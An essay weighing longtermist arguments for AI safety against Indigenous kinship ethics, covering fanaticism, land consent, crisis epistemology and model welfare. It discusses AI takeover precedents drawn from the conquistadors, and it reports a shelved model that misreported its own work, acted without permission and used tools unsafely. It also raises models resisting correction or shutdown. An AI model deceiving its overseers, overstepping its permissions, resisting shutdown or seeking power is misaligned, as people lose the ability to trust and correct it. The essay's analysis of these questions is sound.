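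Longtermists can reply that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", an idea often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, and will be much safer if it survives. Thorstad accepts that this could rescue the argument, but only if the period is short and the later risk is very low. If risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16v. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth 0.4v.

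Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a drop in risk unconvincing. People may grow wiser, but nobody has explained how they would become wise enough to cut the risk by a large factor. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but new technology drives most of the risk, and technology will keep advancing. Colonies on other planets would protect against asteroids, but not against a superintelligent AI that had already taken over the Earth.

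Thorstad leaves aside, in a footnote, the reply that matters most for AI safety, that AI itself could end the dangerous period. If people learn to build very capable systems that stay under control, those systems might help them manage engineered diseases and other threats permanently. Humanity would then have to get through the arrival of advanced AI safely only once. But an AI powerful enough to control every other danger could also keep a bad regime in power permanently, so the reply depends on the right people having and keeping control of it.

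This reply matters even to someone who isn't certain of it. In the discussion under *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a commenter complains that academic critics such as Thorstad neglect uncertainty about which model is right. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and later risk falls to 0.01%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160v. Someone who gives that scenario only a 10% chance should still value the cut at about 16v. This restores much of the argument's force, but the argument now depends on a future that the person thinks unlikely.

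### Small chances of enormous gains

Greaves and MacAskill take this dependence seriously. They imagine a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Philosophers call a theory that demands such gambles fanatical, and Greaves and MacAskill think fanaticism is one of the most likely ways for their argument to fail.

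They have two answers. The first comes from the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who consider a long series of bets, each with a slightly smaller chance of winning than the one before and a far larger prize. Anyone who prefers the first bet to the last must, if their preferences are consistent, at some point refuse a far larger prize because the chance of winning is slightly smaller, which also looks unreasonable.

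The other answer is that the chances aren't so small. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of AI safety spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and people sensibly wear cycle helmets against smaller risks, of one in a million. A donor who gives $10,000 might change the risk by only one in ten billion, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that few ordinary decisions depend on odds that small. But it would be strange if a society ought to fund this work and none of its members had a reason to contribute.

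The work could also backfire. Greaves and MacAskill compare today's longtermists with imaginary medieval ones, who might have tried to secure the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps violently, and never thought of promoting science. They reply that people have to act on the evidence they have, and that it is too pessimistic to think AI safety work is as likely to do harm as good. Thorstad gives the modern example of research on deflecting asteroids, which Ord and others oppose because the same technology could steer one towards the Earth. Each AI safety project needs a similar check for possible harm, even if its expected value is large.

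### Riedener on alienation

Even if strong longtermists are right about which actions would be best, it doesn't follow that people must take them. Greaves and MacAskill argue that someone ought to choose a nearly best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and the act breaks no serious moral constraint. They deny that this argument could justify atrocities such as the guillotine executions in revolutionary France, partly because there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of good.

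Riedener grants the longtermists' numbers but objects to what a life built around them would be like. People in a million years will probably enjoy things nobody can now imagine. Riedener illustrates this with "schmusic", an invented performance of moving magnets for beings who can sense magnetic fields. Someone who works today to bring about schmusic is like a diner who praises a soup they can't taste. Longtermists are in an even worse position, because they don't know which goods they are promoting. They can only aim at future people's welfare, whatever it turns out to consist of, and Riedener calls action of this kind inauthentic.

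Riedener also objects that such work gives a life less meaning. In Riedener's example, Egan donates sperm to a clinic, and Djamila raises the resulting child, Imani, who grows up to love music and care for the environment. Imani's existence depended on both of them, but her good life adds more meaning to Djamila's life than to Egan's because it reflects Djamila's values and devotion. A donor to AI safety is related to people in the far future as Egan is to Imani, but through a vastly longer chain of accidents. Riedener concludes that nobody has to treat the people around them as mere tie-breakers, however many future people there may be.

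The charge is persuasive against a life devoted only to the far future, but it doesn't undermine most of the case for AI safety. Riedener thinks societies should do much more for the far future and that the United States should probably spend more on AI safety. The argument about authenticity also depends on future lives being alien. But a takeover might condemn descendants to pain or captivity, evils that people today understand well. Watene's idea that descendants carry on their ancestors' hopes, which Riedener doesn't discuss, would also give AI safety work more meaning.

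The objection that lives become less meaningful is even harder to apply to governments, which do not have lives. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. Yet Riedener's opening example is a government choosing between aid to Ukraine and AI safety, where the objection has to rest on what citizens care about.

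### A good future, and for whom

Longtermists want more than survival. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) proposes improving the futures in which humanity survives, as well as preventing extinction and takeover by misaligned AI. To illustrate why this could matter with invented numbers, suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it does, will achieve a tenth of the value of the best possible future. The expected value is then 8% of the best. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, while doubling the quality of the future would raise it to 16%. A longtermist who finds numbers like these plausible has to care about who controls AI and what they do with it, even if no AI ever escapes human control.

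In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a participant called OscarD observed that more people will join an effort to prevent extinction than one to change humanity's long-run course. That makes preventing extinction more tractable, but it also leaves work on humanity's values more neglected.

Greaves and MacAskill count future humans and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, biological or not. They think conscious AI could well exist one day. If it does, a universe run by AI might be full of beings whose lives matter, and how bad the takeover was would depend partly on how well those lives went. Greaves and MacAskill leave farm animals out of their comparison with bednets to avoid weighing one species against another. A contributor to the discussion of *Extinction risk and longtermism* gives animals a larger role, arguing that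 a biological weapon that killed every human would probably spare other species. Policies that affect those species for thousands of years would therefore matter whether or not people survive.

Longtermists also disagree about how much these arguments should change priorities. Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney think the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view, and they reach no firm conclusion about the more expansive one.

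### AI safety for people already alive

Someone can reject longtermism and still consider AI safety a top priority. About eight billion people are alive today, so each percentage point of extinction risk means about 80 million expected deaths. This argument doesn't rest on the ideologies that Gebru and Torres criticise, and Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may cost little enough to be justified by its benefits to people alive today.

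On Greaves and MacAskill's rough figures, if $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, it saves 80,000 present lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. That is three times the cost of saving a life with bednets, but far less than rich governments routinely spend to prevent a death. In a survey they cite, published in 2018, the median AI researcher put the risk of existential catastrophe at 5%, fifty times Greaves and MacAskill's own cautious figure. If those catastrophes would kill everyone, and money were equally effective at preventing them, the cost would fall to $250 per life. AI safety would then save lives for less money than bednets do, even without counting future people.

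Longtermism therefore makes the most difference if the risk is low, or if the choice is between a terrible disaster and human extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. If only people now alive count, the second war is slightly worse, because it kills another 80 million on top of nearly eight billion. Parfit thought it was many times worse, and a longtermist would pay far more to make sure that someone survived.

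## Where the two views part

Parfit makes his comparison without considering who would survive the first war. On Watene's account, who survives matters a great deal, because people inherit particular land, waterways and knowledge and owe it to their descendants to pass them on. In the longtermist calculation, a life counts the same regardless of where the person lives or who their ancestors were.

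### A data centre on a community's land

Suppose an AI safety laboratory wants to build a data centre on land belonging to a community of 3,000 people. The community has refused because the centre would drain its river, but the government is willing to overrule the community. The only other site would delay the research by a year, which the laboratory estimates would raise the risk of human extinction by one in a billion. Both views' verdicts on this case are inferences from principles their authors state elsewhere.

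If only people now alive count, avoiding the delay saves eight lives in expectation. Many people would think that too few to justify taking a river from 3,000 people. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the future population (10¹⁴), avoiding the delay saves 100,000 lives, and on their main estimate (10²⁴) it saves 10¹⁵. Someone who simply maximised expected value would still build after counting the harm to the community and its descendants.

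On the kinship view, the laboratory shouldn't build without consent, however large the estimated future population. Kite would have the laboratory start by identifying everyone with a stake in the computer and deciding what to give back. The community might accept a different proposal, such as one that capped the water use and gave it a say in what the machines do. If the community kept refusing, the laboratory would have to use the slower site.

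Longtermists who accept rights as limits on action would usually agree. Greaves and MacAskill's argument doesn't justify breaking serious moral constraints, and here the second site offers another way to do a similar amount of good.

The agreement is fragile, because many people who believe in rights think a right can be overridden when enough lives depend on it. Suppose the threshold is a million lives. On the middle estimate of 10¹⁸ future people, avoiding the delay is worth a billion lives in expectation, so the community loses its river. A longtermist who dislikes this result can hold that the right is absolute, or that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving everyone doesn't count towards the threshold the way a million certain deaths would. The second option is sensible, but it needs a careful defence, since most individual donors to AI safety are also paying for chances that small.

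The case is also difficult for the kinship view if the delay would raise the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. Building now would then save 300 of the community's own members in expectation. Extinction is also wrong on the kinship view because it would end every line of descent, though its wrongness is not proportional to how many people might have lived. The community would therefore have strong reasons of its own to agree to building now. Kite's protocol gives no guidance on what should happen if the community still refused and so endangered everyone else.

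No evidence can settle whether people who may never exist have a claim on anyone. But engineers can find out how much slower the second site is, and outsiders can check the laboratory's estimate of the risk. They should, because people who declared that an emergency required land have often wanted the land themselves.

### Urgency and who pays for it

In *Against Crisis Epistemology* (2020), the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte uses examples to argue that people who perpetrate colonialism often defend it as a response to a crisis. He calls the outlook that lets them do so crisis epistemology. They assume that the danger is unprecedented, so the past offers few lessons, and that it is urgent, so the harm they do in dealing with it is unfortunate but acceptable. Whyte is writing mainly about climate change, so applying his argument to AI is an inference.

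In the 1950s the Dalles Dam in Oregon flooded Celilo Falls, a major Native fishery. American politicians thought the Cold War justified such sacrifices, and one senator thanked "our Indian friends" for the "surrender of the only way of life which some of them knew". In the 1990s a Dutch foundation and the Uganda Wildlife Authority planted eucalyptus on Mount Elgon to offset the emissions of Dutch power companies. Victoria Tauli-Corpuz and Aqqaluk Lynge, whom Whyte quotes, report that the authority violently drove out the Benet, the Indigenous people who lived there, and that park rangers killed more than 50 people in 2004. Whyte finds the same impatience in Jonathan Logan of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, who said in 2020, "We don't have time to argue about social justice."

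Whyte's alternative is "coordination". People who think this way expect constant change, and they judge how ready they are by the state of their kinship relationships, meaning bonds of care, consent and reciprocity. When the US government moved many Native families to large cities in the mid-twentieth century, some households took in and fed newcomers and kept them in touch with their home communities. These networks reached across nations, and people could use them in a real crisis without sacrificing one another.

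Much longtermist writing on AI shares both of the assumptions Whyte criticises. Whyte doesn't deny that climate change is dangerous; the argument is about what people allow themselves to do in response to a danger. Applied to AI, it counts against seizing a river for a data centre, but not against the longtermist claim that AI might escape control.

Moreover, urgency in Whyte's cases was mostly a reason to build something, while worry about AI is often a reason not to. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Slower development would leave more time to seek consent. Whyte's warning applies best to people who argue that their company or country must build powerful AI before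 a worse one does, and that objections can wait.

Longtermists have a strong reply, which is that kinship may take too long to establish. Whyte admits that nobody can establish it overnight and that ecological damage may not be repaired in the meantime. Late repair can still save part of a fishery or a forest, but it would save nothing if an AI took over within months and nobody could remove it. This is a good reason to start building trust early, among governments and companies as well as communities, but people who discover a danger late may have to act without that trust.

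Kinship doesn't guarantee restraint either. Whyte cites Mary Arquette's account of the fur trade, in which Haudenosaunee people, responding to colonial pressures, killed too many beavers and violated their ancient relationship with the animals. Arquette credits a spiritual revival with beginning to turn the people back from this, and says some may doubt that their communities will ever recover.

Some Native writers say that the disaster other people dread has already happened to them. In her introduction to the science fiction anthology *Walking the Clouds* (2012), the Anishinaabe scholar Grace Dillon writes that the Native apocalypse has already taken place. Lawrence Gross, also Anishinaabe, writes of a "post-apocalypse stress syndrome" among Native peoples. A comment under AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* quotes an estimate that Old World diseases killed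 90% to 95% of the Americas' native population, a death toll that justifies the word "apocalypse".

Peoples who lived through the ruin of their nations know things about collapse that forecasters don't. Longtermists can fairly object that experience of survival is a poor guide to extinction, which leaves no survivors. But their way of ranking dangers is also open to objection. The ruin of most Native nations wouldn't qualify as an existential catastrophe, because humanity as a whole went on growing. Longtermists can therefore count every death and still rank the end of a people's world low among dangers.

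The Indigenous writing also discusses extinction. Whyte quotes Jeannette Armstrong, a Syilx writer, on what follows if humans can't live up to their responsibilities as caretakers: "we're not needed here, and we won't be here." Longtermists put survival first and leave other problems for later, whereas for Armstrong, people have to behave well both to survive and to deserve to survive.

How much time people would have to correct problems with AI is partly an empirical question. Whyte's approach requires that people learn and make repairs as they go. They can do this if systems get out of control in small ways first, but not if the first serious failure is one they can't recover from.

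### Rogue machines or their owners

In the 2018 essay by Lewis and colleagues, Pechawis writes that he isn't worried about the danger longtermists fear most, "rogue hyper-intelligences going Skynet" (Skynet is the AI in the *Terminator* films). He fears anonymous hyper-intelligences that work for governments and corporations and carry out social, economic and military strategies on a vast scale. They would act on the values that fostered genocide against Indigenous people and brought the world to the brink of environmental collapse, and they would be even less accountable to the public than their creators.

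Pechawis gives no reason for thinking the first danger unlikely, and the second danger doesn't rule it out. The essay's conclusion compares Ito's Singularitarians with colonisers, partly on the grounds that they want to harness AI's powers for "their tribe first and foremost". The four authors offer no evidence about what particular researchers want. The charge fits a company racing for profit much better than someone trying to slow that company down.

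Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, also draws on the conquest of the Americas, but he compares AI to the conquerors. His post for AI Impacts doesn't discuss the 2018 essay. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and conquered an empire of several million people within about two years. Pizarro attacked the larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with only somewhat better technology and cunning can occasionally conquer large parts of the world, so an AI might not need godlike powers to do it.

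A commenter objected that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo first added a caveat that limited the lesson to times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. Afonso's campaign supports his argument, since plague played no part in it, but Afonso only wanted ports. Kokotajlo says the cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI.

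The history also makes it hard to separate a rogue agent from an obedient one. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and he defeated the force that the Spanish governor of Cuba sent to arrest him, yet Spain kept the empire he won. It probably made little difference to the Aztecs whether he was following orders. He also depended on at least 80,000 Native allies, who joined about 1,000 Spaniards in the final assault on the capital. The Spanish later betrayed these allies and broke their treaties with them. Kokotajlo imagines AI taking power in a similar way. A faction of humans with AI advisers defeats the rest, and the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers. The corporate AI that Pechawis fears could be the first stage of that scenario.

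Events of 2026 give each side evidence for a mild form of what it fears. In September, OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during testing. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even where that might be unsafe. The model was more capable than its predecessor but worse in both these respects. The cancellation followed a summer of reports of AI systems going rogue across the industry.

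After this, it is hard to dismiss rogue behaviour as science fiction. But a model that oversteps its instructions is not necessarily seeking power, and OpenAI's tests caught the problem. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision to shelve the model. The company had set the standard, run the tests and judged the result, and by mid-November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Even if it judged well both times, one company has a good deal of power over systems that many people use.

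The evidence for Pechawis's fear of a new genocide is more ordinary. Sinclair and Craig both object to companies building AI from cultural knowledge that Indigenous people never agreed to share, which can happen even when AI does what it is told. This practice is still very far from genocide, just as GPT-6.1 Astra was very far from Skynet.

A public register of serious AI incidents could help compare the two dangers. Investigators would record whether each system defied its operator or did what the operator wanted, and after a few years the totals would show which kind of incident does more damage. The totals would be a poor guide to the risk of a takeover, because a takeover might happen only once.

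### Kin that might not bow back

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously and still wants people to meet AI with something like respect. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he asks how agents with different values should treat one another. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what human minds can.) In the opening essay, he complains that people talk about AI as a tool or a competitor and forget that it may also be a "fellow-creature".

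Carlsmith tells the story of Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska. Treadwell petted them, spoke of his love for them and refused to put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Werner Herzog, who made a film about Treadwell, saw "no kinship, no understanding, no mercy" in the bears' faces. Carlsmith is willing to bow to aliens or AIs as fellow inhabitants of the universe, but asks whether they would bow back.

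He still thinks Treadwell was right to see bears as fellow creatures. But what people owe a being and how far they can trust it are separate questions, and Treadwell could have fenced his camp while still treating the bears as kin. This distinction removes much of the conflict between kinship and control. Lewis and colleagues never say that people must trust every relative, and longtermists who want to restrain AI needn't think of it as a mere thing.

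AI may be harder to read than a bear, because it could have reasons to seem more bonded to people than it is. Whyte retells an Anishinaabe story with much the same warning, in which people have to decide whether settlers are showing them the face of kinship or the face of death, knowing that the first can mask the second. Whyte doesn't apply the story to AI, but it shows that a tradition built on kinship can also teach suspicion.

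Carlsmith also worries about too much suspicion. He thinks some arguments about AI risk, especially those of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, push people towards seeking ever more control over the future and trusting ever fewer agents with it, humans included. Peoples whom colonisers judged unfit to govern themselves have reason to share that worry. *Being nicer than Clippy*, whose title refers to the paperclip-making AI, argues that human ethics already has ways, such as tolerance and respect for boundaries, to share power among those who want different things. Carlsmith doesn't think these are enough to ensure a good future. A reader who admired the series replied that it would be nice to handle the risk this way, but that no viable plan for doing so exists.

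Carlsmith also defends an attitude he calls "green", which values humility and a respect that goes beyond not trampling on others' interests. He lists "stereotypes of Native Americans" among its associations. He arrives indirectly at ideas that Arista, Pechawis and Kite had already applied to AI in their own words.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, effective 12 November. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026), the ban covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research, and Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Kite would consider that an irrelevant question to start with. But the 2018 essay claims that treating human-like things as slaves debases the master, and this supports such a ban whether or not the models feel anything. The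 ban falls well short of kinship, since Anthropic still decides how its models change and what they are for.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer, and he calls protecting their welfare "very dangerous", as TechSpot reported in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026). He says models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. This is a better objection to some ways of training models than to a rule about how customers behave. Researchers could test his claim by training two copies of a model, teaching only one that its welfare matters, and comparing how each responds when someone tries to correct it or shut it down. The result could contradict Suleyman, because a system that expects people to treat it decently has less to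 gain by resisting them.

Relational design has so far been tried very little on the problem of control. Hua Kiʻi, the Hawaiian vocabulary app from the 2019 residency, is a fair example of its uses. Its makers built it around a particular language, following the working group's guideline on locality. If the app fails, a learner gets the wrong word and can ask someone else. The app has no goals of its own and cannot resist being deleted, so even a perfect version would be no evidence that the same approach can keep a powerful AI in check. To find out, developers would have to apply the guidelines to an agent like GPT-6.1 Astra, then measure whether it asked before it acted and told the truth about what it had done.
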